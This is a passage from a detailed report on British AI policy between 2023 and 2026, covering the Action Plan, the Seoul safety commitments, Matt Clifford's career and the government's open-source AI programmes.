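Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, warned the committee about a "government-protected cartel" that used speculative risks to keep out competitors. It had recently led an investment in Mistral, the French developer of open models. Microsoft and Google, which sold access to closed models, said that they supported openness but that powerful open models needed more guardrails. Each company's position matched its financial interests, which makes its evidence less informative. Neil Lawrence is a more persuasive witness because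 he also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", even though his professorship at Cambridge is named after Google's DeepMind.

The committee also looked at AISI's chair, Hogarth, who had invested extensively in AI companies before he joined the government. DSIT said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The peers found no suggestion that his investments were linked to any change of policy, but they wanted the government to publish more about how it handled such conflicts. They also recommended that DSIT and regulators measure how new policies affected competition, and have people argue systematically against their proposals.

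Almost a year before the Action Plan, the cross-party committee of peers also complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". In 2023 ministers had disbanded the AI Council, whose job included supporting the growth of AI in Britain, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee wanted a "more positive vision", with more computing power, better skills and support for university spin-outs.

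### The government's reply

Donelan (2024) sent the government's reply to Stowell on 17 April, and Parliament published it on 2 May. In her covering letter, Donelan agreed that language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. Stowell (2024) was pleased that the government shared the committee's view of the stakes and the general approach, but she wanted it to go further. Computer Weekly reported that she criticised the government's lack of action to protect competition and guard against capture, and called its copyright position "inadequate and deteriorating".

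Donelan replied on 16 May that the government was pursuing a balanced strategy, and she referred Stowell to the February policy. Any compulsory tests would therefore have to meet the conditions DSIT had set for legislation. The Lords did not debate the report until November 2024, when Donelan's party was in opposition.

### The last weeks: Seoul and the Commons

On 21 May, at the summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that point. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France.

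The signatories included Meta, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (the Chinese company now known as Z.AI), all of which published model weights. Zhipu's signature slightly narrowed the gap that the Lords had noticed, but it did not oblige the company to let AISI test its models.

The commitments contained no separate rule for open release and mentioned weights only in connection with protecting unreleased ones. In principle, though, the general promise was harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI, because Meta could count only precautions that would still work after a stranger had fine-tuned the model. How much this mattered in practice depended on where Meta set its threshold, since each company chose its own. In February 2025 Meta said in a published framework that it would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the danger. This was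 a real concession from the best-known advocate of open release, but no government could enforce it.

Sunak called the general election the day after the companies signed. On 28 May, two days before Parliament dissolved, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI governance. The MPs were worried by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release, and they asked the government to name any developer that refused access. They cared more about whether the market offered enough variety than about whether models were open or closed.

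The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved inadequate, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether its conditions for a law had been met. Nine months earlier the committee had asked for an AI bill in the next King's Speech, but it was now prepared to wait.

### What Labour inherited

By the time Labour won the July 2024 election, the Conservatives had softened or postponed several of the firmer ideas on AI security and left the rest to the companies. There was little left to retreat from, so it is hard to argue that the retreat began with Labour's victory.

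| Subject | What had happened to it | Position at the election |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Voluntary | Developers decided whether to give AISI a model, and could ignore its findings |
| Risk thresholds | Voluntary | Companies set their own under the Seoul commitments |
| Guidance for developers | Voluntary | DSIT planned to update its October 2023 list of practices by the end of 2024 |
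| Open release | Softened, then deferred | The warning had become a set of policy questions for the summer |
| Binding duties | Deferred | Ministers expected to need them eventually, but had set no date |
| Recall and take-down powers | Not adopted | The Lords had asked for them and ministers had not proposed them |

The government was still interested in the risks themselves. Camrose told the Lords committee that AISI would have about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, and the peers complained that ministers thought about safety too much. Sunak's government was willing to pay for research into dangerous models but reluctant to give anyone the power to stop their release. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, which went further than anything Sunak had been prepared to introduce.

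## What does the AI Opportunities Action Plan say about safety and open models?

Labour's first major document on AI was a plan for economic growth. Within days of the July 2024 election, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, to work out how Britain could gain more from AI. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, an investment company that helps people found technology start-ups. He led the review from 22 July to 3 September, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), and the government published the plan on 13 January 2025.

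*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations in three parts. The first 30 are about what a country needs before it can do much with AI: computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. Clifford wanted the government to expand public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, and to create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity more quickly. The next 19 recommendations aim to get public services and businesses to use AI. The third part, on building frontier AI in Britain, has only one recommendation, which is to create a new unit called UK Sovereign AI.

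The plan was an independent report, so its recommendations became policy only where ministers accepted them. Ministers replied on the day it was published, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). They agreed to 47 recommendations and partly agreed to two others, which covered licensing British media as training data and visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. On copyright, they only pointed to a consultation they had already launched.

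Clifford's first principle was to "be on the side of innovators". He wanted the government to ask whether each policy would benefit people and organisations trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK. This is a useful check on pointless paperwork, but it is a poor test of a safety rule because it leaves out anyone a new technology might hurt. It also can't settle an argument about open release, since a start-up that builds on freely available weights and a company that sells access to a closed model are both innovators.

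### The "asymmetric bet"

Clifford's case for acting quickly and spending heavily has four steps:

1. Nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue.
2. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from using today's models and from its investment in computing and skills.
3. If progress continues, a country that hosts advanced AI and owns part of it may help to shape the future of science, technology and work, while other countries may have to accept decisions made abroad.
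4. Britain therefore risks much more by investing and preparing too little than by doing too much.

He called this a "crucial asymmetric bet". To support the first step, he noted that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. This premise has held up well so far.

The second step is weaker because Clifford did not estimate what a losing bet would cost. Data centres use land and electricity that other people want, and the government could spend the money on something else. He did give a figure for the possible gain, an extra £400 billion for the economy by 2030 if businesses and public services adopted AI. It comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First.

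Clifford's most serious omission is how dangerous AI might become, since his two futures differ only in how fast it improves. The Government Office for Science had imagined rapid progress going badly in several of its 2030 scenarios. If advanced AI helps terrorists make a pathogen, for example, the future in which Clifford's bet succeeds most may also be the one in which Britain suffers most.

Clifford could reply that Britain faces these dangers whether or not it invests, because American and Chinese companies will build the models anyway. He did argue that the countries that decide how AI systems operate, "including their approach to safety", will have great influence over everyone's lives. This is a decent argument, but it depends on investment bringing influence, and he gave little reason to think it would. Owning part of a British start-up doesn't give a government influence over what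 OpenAI releases. His fourth step also supports spending on safety at least as well as spending on data centres, since a country can be underprepared for an attack as well as for an economic boom.

His worry about dependence now looks more justified. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026).

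### What Clifford wrote about safety

Most of the material on safety is in section 1.4, on "safe and trusted AI development and adoption". Clifford began the section by praising Britain's approach to regulation as an advantage over countries with stricter rules. He wrote that the government must protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI, with particular attention to marginalised groups, but "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential".

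He did not name those risks. The Action Plan says that AI safety matters and that Britain is good at it, but does not mention biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking or loss of control. It discusses cyber security mainly as an industry that good regulation had helped to grow.

Recommendation 23 is the most important for frontier AI. Clifford wanted the government to keep supporting AISI and to expand its research on testing models, the basic science of safety and how society can withstand the effects of AI. He noted that AISI was the first such institute to test frontier models before their release, and that this gave Britain influence abroad. He also thought it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. He did not discuss whether it should regulate them, which fits Labour's manifesto promise to do so.

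But he added that a top priority of any regulation should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. He knew that AISI's access to models was not guaranteed. A few days after Bletchley, he had told MPs that the companies' agreement on testing was not binding, and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". If AISI became an inspector with powers to punish, companies might share less with it. A law that obliged them to hand over their models, though, would make their goodwill much less important. Clifford did not say which kind of law he preferred.

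Recommendation 29 was to support AI assurance, the tools and services that check whether an AI system performs as its seller claims. Clifford proposed government-backed assurance tools and more money for an AISI grants programme on AI's wider effects on society, with the stated aim of increasing trust and adoption. Assurance can help a hospital check whether a diagnostic tool is accurate, but it does much less to prevent misuse, because a model can work exactly as its developer intended and still help somebody plan an attack.

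Other recommendations in Section 1.4, however, put pressure on regulators to promote AI. Clifford wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI, but he did not propose a matching report on the harm it had prevented. If regulators still lacked the incentive to help, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products, override the rules of individual sectors and take on the liability.

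### Which document never mentioned safety?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan contains at least one of the words "safety", "harm", "existential" and "threat". On 13 January the press reported that none of them appeared in the government's announcement. A month later, after AISI changed its name, the same claim was made about "the document" that set out Labour's "Plan for Change", Starmer's general programme for government, which AI was supposed to help deliver. Readers could easily think the claim was about the Action Plan.

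The UK government announced the plan in a press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Starmer's office gave journalists a statement late on the Sunday, before his speech and the fuller details on Monday, so the earliest stories relied mostly on it. In the release, the government promised to put AI "into the veins of this enterprising nation" and complained that "blockers" had controlled public discussion for too long. Kyle said that Britain had been an "often cautious" bystander. Neither he, Starmer, the chancellor Rachel Reeves nor Clifford mentioned safety, though the word appears much further down, in a supportive quotation from the head of Salesforce's British business.

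In the Action Plan, Clifford listed leadership on AI safety among Britain's main strengths and made recommendations on AISI and assurance. The word "threat" appears once, in a passage about police software, and "harm" and "existential" do not appear. In the formal response, Starmer praised Britain's "world-leading infrastructure for AI safety", and DSIT promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models and to make AISI a statutory body.

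Some journalists described the Action Plan more accurately. TechRepublic's *UK's New AI Action Plan Aims to Position Country as a Global Powerhouse* found "relatively few nods to AI safety" compared with the measures to boost innovation. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the plan as "scarcely mentioning safety", which is harsh but defensible.

On 13 January, ministers had a safety policy written down in a table that few people would read, but they left it out of their press release. This fits the idea that the government dropped safety concerns from its public messages more than from its work, although a single press release is weak evidence.

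### What Clifford wrote about openness

Clifford mentioned open source in three recommendations, and DSIT's replies were a little more cautious than his proposals.

| Recommendation | Clifford's proposal | DSIT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Use a consistent framework for sourcing AI and, "where appropriate", support open-source solutions that other organisations can adopt | Agreed to write the framework, without mentioning open source |
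| 42 | Mandate reusable code, and open-source it where possible | Agreed to open-source code "whenever appropriate", in line with the Technology Code of Practice |
| 45 | Publish guidance, case studies and open-source solutions on a shared "AI Knowledge Hub" | Agreed to pilot the hub |

DSIT also promised, as a "quick win", to open-source one or two AI tools that public bodies were already piloting.

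All three recommendations are in the second part of the Action Plan and are about the software that public bodies build, buy and share. If one council pays for a tool, other councils can reuse the code, even if the tool relies on a closed model. An "open-source solution" could include an open-weight model, but Clifford never mentioned weights. He also wrote nothing about openness in the passages on frontier AI and its regulation.

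The Action Plan neither "embraced open models", as people often say it did, nor opposed them. Clifford did not propose to fund them, favour them in government contracts or protect developers' freedom to publish them, but he did not repeat any of the 2023 warnings either. Ministers' programmes for open models came later, and it is easy to read them back into the January text.

He knew about the problem. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken six days after Bletchley, he named open source as one of the big questions that had been hardest to agree on. He gave the MPs the main arguments on both sides, including the opponents' view that releasing a dangerous model openly was "irreversible proliferation". He expected open source to be one of the hardest issues for policymakers worldwide. He also said governments needed to test the full model, not just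 a chatbot version, if a company planned to open it.

Clifford may have left all this out because his job was to write about growth, or because he expected the promised law to deal with it. But if the government followed his recommendations and helped a British company build a frontier model, somebody would have to decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing them would let British firms and public services run the model without depending on a supplier, which was one of his aims. But it would also make it harder for the company to charge for access, and he wanted the country to share in the profits.

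### UK Sovereign AI and national security

UK Sovereign AI was Clifford's most ambitious proposal. He thought Britain's national and economic security might depend by 2030 on having "national champions", meaning British companies that could compete at the frontier. He did not expect private investors alone to fund a new challenger, especially over the following two or three years, because the existing leaders were so far ahead. He wanted the government to intervene as Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board did in the 1960s.

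The unit would make large bets on a few strategically important areas of research. It could invest in companies, set up joint ventures with them or promise to buy a product before it existed. It could also offer companies sites for data centres, access to valuable public data and help recruiting from abroad. In exchange, Britain would get a share of the financial gains and some influence over how frontier AI was governed.

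Clifford's offer to companies also included "deep collaboration with the national security community", but he did not explain what this would involve. It could mean contracts with the intelligence agencies, advice on stopping foreign spies from stealing a model's weights, or secret information that would help a company test for dangerous abilities. These would affect safety very differently. He presented the collaboration as something the state would give companies, not as a check on what they could release.

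The meaning of "security" had also shifted. In the October 2023 papers it mostly meant protection from people who might misuse a model, while in the Action Plan it mostly means that Britain should not have to rely on other countries for an important technology. Recommendation 5, on the security of AI infrastructure, is about protecting data centres and suggests working with the intelligence agencies. Preventing misuse and reducing reliance on other countries can conflict, because a powerful open-weight model makes a country less dependent on foreign suppliers but is also available to its enemies.

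DSIT agreed to create a "new function" to support national champions and help them build relationships with the national security community. It listed data, computing and recruitment among the function's tasks, but not direct investment. The government told Parliament that the team would operate with "the agility of the Vaccines Task Force", which bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

### The criticism in January 2025

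Safety aside, most early criticism came from people who wanted the government to go further or faster. The trade association techUK strongly welcomed the recommendations, but in *The UK's AI moment* it called the details "mixed", particularly on visas and on when the new computing power would arrive. It also wanted a plan for semiconductor supply and a commitment to an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Clifford had not reviewed the need for exascale computing outside AI, but he had urged ministers to settle the matter as soon as possible.

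DSIT addressed some of this in its response. It promised a long-term computing strategy by spring 2025 and extended the life of Archer2, the national scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, to November 2026. On visas, it in effect declined most of what Clifford had asked for, saying that talented graduates could already come to Britain by several other routes.

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, was harsher. In *If the UK wants AI Action*, it pointed out that three companies had promised, but not yet spent, the £14 billion of private investment in the announcement, which the government's press release had described as "committed". Luke Alvarez of the investment firm Hiro Capital said that Britain needed much more energy, quickly, and that its net zero policy stood in the way. Ministers had announced an AI Energy Council to look for clean sources of power.

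The government gave its fullest answer on safety in February, when it renamed AISI. Kyle told Parliament that none of the Action Plan's benefits were possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". The January press release did not include that statement, though including it would not have required any change in policy.

### Clifford, from Bletchley to Anthropic

Clifford's career makes it hard to divide the people behind British AI policy into a safety camp and a growth camp. DSIT's register shows that he became Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit in August 2023 and joined AISI's advisory board the day after the summit ended. He became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities the day the Action Plan was published. Throughout this time he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research.

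In 2023 he explained to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee how safety and growth fitted together. People often asked him why an entrepreneur would emphasise safety, he said, and his answer was that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". Section 1.4 of the Action Plan rests on much the same idea. But he also told the MPs that anyone building "something unusually powerful" should "face unusual scrutiny", a principle the Action Plan does not include.

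He had many technology investments, as one would expect from his job. The register lists direct stakes in about forty companies, including Helsing, a German firm that makes AI for defence. As Starmer's adviser, he could not make new investments in AI and had to withdraw from any discussion in which he had a financial interest. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company. DSIT's February 2025 version of the register lists these conditions for the adviser's job but none for the six weeks he spent leading the review.

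Clifford stepped down as adviser in 2025. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, to lead its work with governments outside North America (The Stack). He planned to remain chair of ARIA. Anthropic said that he would withdraw from any ARIA business involving the company, and that ARIA's executives made the agency's spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

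Two days later Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in her letter to Narayan, which the House of Commons published. She asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone leave the room.

On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. The next day Byrne put further questions to the business secretary in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He wanted the government to publish its assessment of the conflict, and asked whether it would review the rules on moving between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

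The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, before the job became public. Clifford would stay at ARIA until 6 November. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald defended these arrangements but asked officials to look at strengthening the department's process for handling conflicts of interest.

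The MPs asked about ARIA, not about how Clifford had written the Action Plan. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* went further, arguing that British start-ups would now have to compete with the man who was supposed to champion them. That is a reasonable complaint about people moving between government and industry, but it is little evidence of bias in the plan published in January 2025. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so a plan written to suit the company might have warned against open release or proposed limits on it, but Clifford's plan did neither.

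## How did ministers come to promote open models?

Clifford's plan left ministers without a policy on open models. They developed one over the next two years, mainly through small programmes to make software for public services. Ministers began to use open models in government, pay people to build with them and describe Britain as a natural home for openness. The programmes did not change what developers could publish, since Britain had never restricted it.

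### A fellowship paid for by Meta

On 11 July 2025 the government announced the Open-Source AI Fellowship, which would bring AI specialists into Whitehall for a year. To fund it, Meta gave $1 million (about £740,000) to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to the government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the fellows would join the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a DSIT team that builds AI tools for the civil service. The team's best-known product is Humphrey, a set of tools that summarise documents, take notes and sort consultation responses.

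The fellows would work with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The government suggested that they might:

- speed up planning decisions with tools trained on British law and policy
- translate sensitive documents for national security staff without the text leaving government systems
- build assistants that would still work for NHS staff or emergency crews during a power cut or network failure

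It promised to open-source all of this work, though presumably not any secret documents that went into it.

Kyle's main example of what the fellows could achieve was Caddy, an assistant that finds guidance for Citizens Advice staff during calls. Early tests on 1,000 calls suggested it could halve response times, and the government published its code for other call centres to use. But ministers didn't say which model Caddy relied on. The announcement treated both Caddy's code and Llama's weights as open-source AI, and did not mention misuse of either.

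The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) described the scheme as a pilot that Meta, DSIT and the institute would deliver together. Applicants had to work for a British organisation, which would lend them to DSIT and could claim back up to £85,000 of their annual salary.

The government named five fellows on 27 January 2026 in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Armin Mustafa of the University of Surrey and Shan Luo of King's College London both work on computer vision. Frank Soboczenski of the University of York specialises in safety-critical systems, and Mingfei Sun of the University of Manchester in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding good results. Angus Williams came from the Turing Institute. Some of their work would use images and video to help councils decide which roads and other infrastructure to repair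 first. They would also build tools that defence and national security teams could run offline or inside a secured network.

In the same press release, the government announced that Anthropic would help it build an assistant for job seekers. Anthropic's models are closed, so ministers had not decided to use only open ones.

### A question about Chinese models

By then many of the most popular open models were Chinese. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 model in the same month as the Action Plan, and other Chinese models followed. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, estimated in *Open Source* (2026) that Chinese models made up about 50 to 60 per cent of recent adoption of new open models, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for American ones.

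In December 2025 an MP asked the technology secretary how the spread of Chinese open-source AI might affect Britain. Narayan answered for the department on 12 December, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. He said that open-sourcing a model decentralised control over it and let more developers experiment, which could help innovation, competition and transparency. He also admitted that it might let malicious actors "remove safeguards and fine-tune models for harmful purposes", much the same danger that DSIT had described in October 2023.

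He offered a modest response. The government would keep monitoring developments, and AISI would keep testing open and closed models, wherever they came from. Consumers and businesses should consider whether they trusted the organisation hosting a model, and could read NCSC guidance on how AI tools handle personal information.

Most of this concerns choosing a trustworthy supplier. That matters for a British company that types its customers' details into a chatbot running on servers in China, but it won't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights and runs the model himself. Only AISI's testing bears on the risk that Narayan had just admitted, and AISI can't stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards. Narayan promised no new law, restriction or funding.

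### "The home of global open source AI talent"

Narayan went much further two months later. In *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, Narayan (2026) promised technology founders that Britain would be "the home of global open source AI talent". He described this as part of a British tradition of technology that gives ordinary people more control, from the first proposal for the World Wide Web to the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that children can program.

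As evidence that the government was already doing this, Narayan cited the Meta fellowship and the software that AISI had published for testing AI. Governments, companies and academics around the world use AISI's tools, which include Inspect, for running model evaluations, and ControlArena. They are a good example of openness helping safety, because a researcher in another country can repeat AISI's tests or improve them. But the tools are ordinary open-source software, not AI models, and someone could admire everything in Narayan's speech and still think that a company should keep its most dangerous model closed.

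He announced more practical help on 10 June 2026, during London Tech Week. DSIT and the American chip company Nvidia had just held a hackathon, a short competition in which hundreds of developers built tools for public services and cities. According to the UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026), an Open-Source AI Builder Fund would give the strongest projects 160,000 GPU-hours on public computers, worth over £500,000. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Experts from i.AI would also mentor the winners.

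The winning entries included WaitWise, which looks for NHS patients who have been overlooked on waiting lists and drafts letters to them, and NeMo-Ray, which uses satellites to keep 999 services running when phone masts fail. Publishing either seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

Narayan also created an Open-Source AI Dev Board of ten Britain-based developers under 30, and would chair its roundtables in 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*, he said the board would put developers at the heart of the government's "open source AI strategy". The press release did not say whether the board would discuss security or include anyone who worked on security.

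His argument for openness was partly about power. He said people were told too often that AI was inevitable, and that Britain should insist on its own agency instead. He also said the best tools would come from people who shared their code and let others improve it, not from "a handful of companies" working behind closed doors. This is plausible for tools, since a small team that understands hospital waiting lists may well build a better product than OpenAI would. It would be much less convincing for models, because the most capable ones in 2026 came from a handful of companies that kept them closed.

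He also cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a British technology opened to the world. Its release greatly helped medical research. But AlphaFold is closely related to the protein-design tools whose open release had worried DSIT in 2023, and neither that concern nor the warning Narayan had given Parliament six months earlier appeared in the June press release.

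### How large were these programmes?

They were tiny compared with the rest of the growth agenda. The government said in January 2026 that it had met its commitments on 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations, and its progress report gives the main sums. The table compares these with the fellowship and the later Builder Fund.

| Programme | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Builder Fund | Over £500,000 of computing time | Government |
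| Open-Source AI Fellowship | $1 million, about £740,000 | Meta |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Government |
| AISI, from the 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Government |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Government |
| Expansion of public computing by 2030 | £2 billion | Government |
| AI Growth Zones | £28.2 billion | Mainly private investors |

If ministers were replacing a safety policy with an open-source policy, they spent very little on the new one. The Builder Fund and the fellowship together come to about £1.2 million, and AISI's settlement was nearly 200 times as large. The computing time in the Builder Fund equals about 18 GPUs running non-stop for a year, which is useful for a small team adapting an existing model but far too little to train a frontier one. The January progress report mentions neither the fellowship nor open models, though the government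 published it in the same month that it named the fellows.

On 2 December 2026 the government announced a £2 million contract for Doubleword, a British company founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford. Over 18 months, Doubleword will give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The contract is worth more than the fellowship and the Builder Fund combined, but only about one per cent of the £180 million procurement programme that pays for it.

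### Are open models cheaper?

Ministers gave several reasons for using open models, beginning with cost. In July 2025 the government said the models could save taxpayers money and help unlock up to £45 billion in productivity gains across the public sector. Meta repeated the figure, but neither explained how much of it would depend on using open models. A good summary saves a civil servant the same amount of time whether an open or a closed model wrote it.

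Open models save departments money in some cases. A closed supplier normally charges for each request, while anyone can download an open model for free, but the department then has to provide the computers, electricity and engineers. A tax office that processes millions of similar letters all year would keep its machines busy, so the cost of each letter may be very low. A small agency that needs a model for a few reports a month would be paying for expensive equipment that mostly sits idle.

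The Tony Blair Institute strongly favours openness, but it advises governments against quotas for open-source software and says that an ordinary commercial product will sometimes be cheaper. It also gives an awkward example from i.AI, which built a tool called Redbox for analysing complicated documents but found that most civil servants just wanted secure access to a basic language model. i.AI retired Redbox as commercial tools improved.

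Doubleword's contract is a more direct attempt to make open models cheaper, since they cost money to run even when their weights are free. The company aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, and it had already tripled efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol.

### Do they make Britain less dependent?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued for the fellowship mainly on the grounds of independence. He wrote in *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent* that government would own whatever the fellows built and could adapt it without being tied to closed suppliers' contracts or systems. Narayan made a broader version of the argument when the Treasury announced its AI spending in October 2026, saying that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's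 ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

American policy had made the worry more pressing. OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, wrote in July 2026 that a presidential order restricting access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had "crystallised" fears about relying on the United States. It thought the order had driven users towards Chinese open models. James Drayson, who runs the British AI company Locai Labs, said in Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* that organisations were moving back to running models on their own premises. His company has an interest in that trend, but the reasoning is sound, because no foreign government can switch off a model that a British department already holds.

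But the department will want a better model in a year or two. If Meta or a Chinese company stops publishing weights, the department will have to keep the old model or go back to a closed supplier. It probably also needs American chips to run either. The Tony Blair Institute says that adopting open models does not remove these dependencies, and calls openness "not a silver bullet for sovereignty". In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting says a business that runs open-weight models on British machines may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" if foreign companies still control the most capable AI.

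Critics had made a similar complaint about Meta. City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line* reported their concern that relying on a dominant American company with a poor privacy record was hard to reconcile with the aim of sovereign AI. The newspaper warned that government might replace one form of lock-in with another, and noted doubts about how open Llama was. OpenUK, Meta's partner for the launch of Llama 2 in 2023, now says the model was "never open source" but still considers its release an important step.

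Lock-in is a fair concern, but less of one with an open model than with a closed one. If i.AI builds a planning tool around Llama and later changes models, it will have to repeat some tests and retrain parts of the system, but it will keep its code, data and a working copy of the old version. Government can also design systems to make switching easier. On the same day as the Doubleword contract, it awarded £3.1 million to Arondite, a defence company, for software that lets the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing all the underlying systems.

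Meta's possible influence on policy is harder to deal with. The company had a large commercial interest in how governments treated open models, and it was helping to run a government programme that would display their value. A week before the fellowship's launch, it had published a report with the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, urging government to treat open-source AI as a genuine option. There is no evidence that Meta's money changed any decision about regulation, and $1 million is not much to either Meta or the government. But the government could easily have paid for five fellows itself, which would have given people less reason to ask whether Meta had influenced policy.

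### Would openness build a British industry?

Open weights clearly help small companies, but Britain may not gain more from them than other countries do. Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, points out that an open licence lets anyone, including competitors, use the work for any purpose. If a Manchester start-up publishes an excellent medical model, a much larger American company may make the money from it. Brock argues that Britain has let this happen for decades, and she wants a British foundation to look after open projects and help keep more of their value in the country.

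OpenUK and the Tony Blair Institute agree that Britain should not spend heavily on a large model of its own. The institute expects any such model to fall behind the frontier within months and would prefer Britain to become very good at adapting existing ones. Its paper *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposed a national Open-Source AI Lab for this purpose. OpenUK sees the best opportunities in agents and developer tools, where British-born projects such as AutoGPT and OpenClaw have attracted large followings.

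Some in the industry disagree. Two days before Narayan's June speech, the British company Cosine announced a plan to build a model from scratch on Isambard-AI, with support from BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). The model would give British customers a domestic supplier, but it would do little for openness unless Cosine publishes the weights.

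The June package was too small to settle any of this. In *Capability, control and growth*, Public First, the consultancy behind Clifford's £400 billion estimate, proposes a tax-style "investment credit" for British open-source AI companies that would cost £69 million a year. It expects a return of more than 20 to 1, which would be extraordinary for any industrial subsidy and deserves some suspicion. Still, the proposal suggests what a serious attempt might cost. In ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI*, Andy Whitehurst of the technology company Sopra Steria welcomed the Builder Fund but said that Britain's small market and limits on data use could still deter AI companies.

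### A ministry runs its own model

The strongest reason for using open models is that government can keep sensitive data on its own systems. The Tony Blair Institute even argues that open-source AI, which many people see as a security risk, often makes governments more secure. This is only partly right, as the following example shows.

Suppose a ministry needs to translate thousands of secret foreign documents. If it uses a closed model over the internet, every document goes to the supplier's servers, where an employee might read it, a hacker might steal it or a foreign court might demand it. Some suppliers will install a closed model in a customer's secure building, which removes most of these risks, but the ministry still depends on the supplier's terms and can't inspect or freely alter the model.

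With an open-weight model, the ministry's engineers download the file, check that it matches the developer's original and carry it to machines with no internet connection. They compare its translations with existing ones by human linguists, then train it a little further on military vocabulary. Once satisfied, they keep that version unchanged, limit who can use it and keep their own record of every request.

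This makes the ministry safer because the documents never leave the building and the system keeps working if the network fails or the developer goes bankrupt. But it doesn't guarantee good translations. Nobody can read weights line by line as they would read ordinary code, so the engineers might miss a hidden flaw, including one that a hostile developer put there deliberately. They also have to find and fix any problems themselves.

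The file the ministry downloaded is still on a public website. Fraudsters can download it too, strip out the safeguards and use it to write thousands of convincing letters to British pensioners. The ministry's locked room does not stop them, and the developer cannot recall either copy. They would have had the same access if the ministry had bought a closed model, because the weights would still have been online. A government adds to this risk only if its money or encouragement leads someone to publish a more dangerous model than they otherwise would have, and the programmes of 2025 and 2026 mostly paid for modest tools and for running existing models.

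## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

On 14 February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for danger, the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute dropped its work on bias and added a team on crime, but kept its research on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Many people still took the new name as a sign that Britain was giving up on AI safety, largely because of what had happened at the AI summit in Paris earlier that week.

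### The summit in Paris

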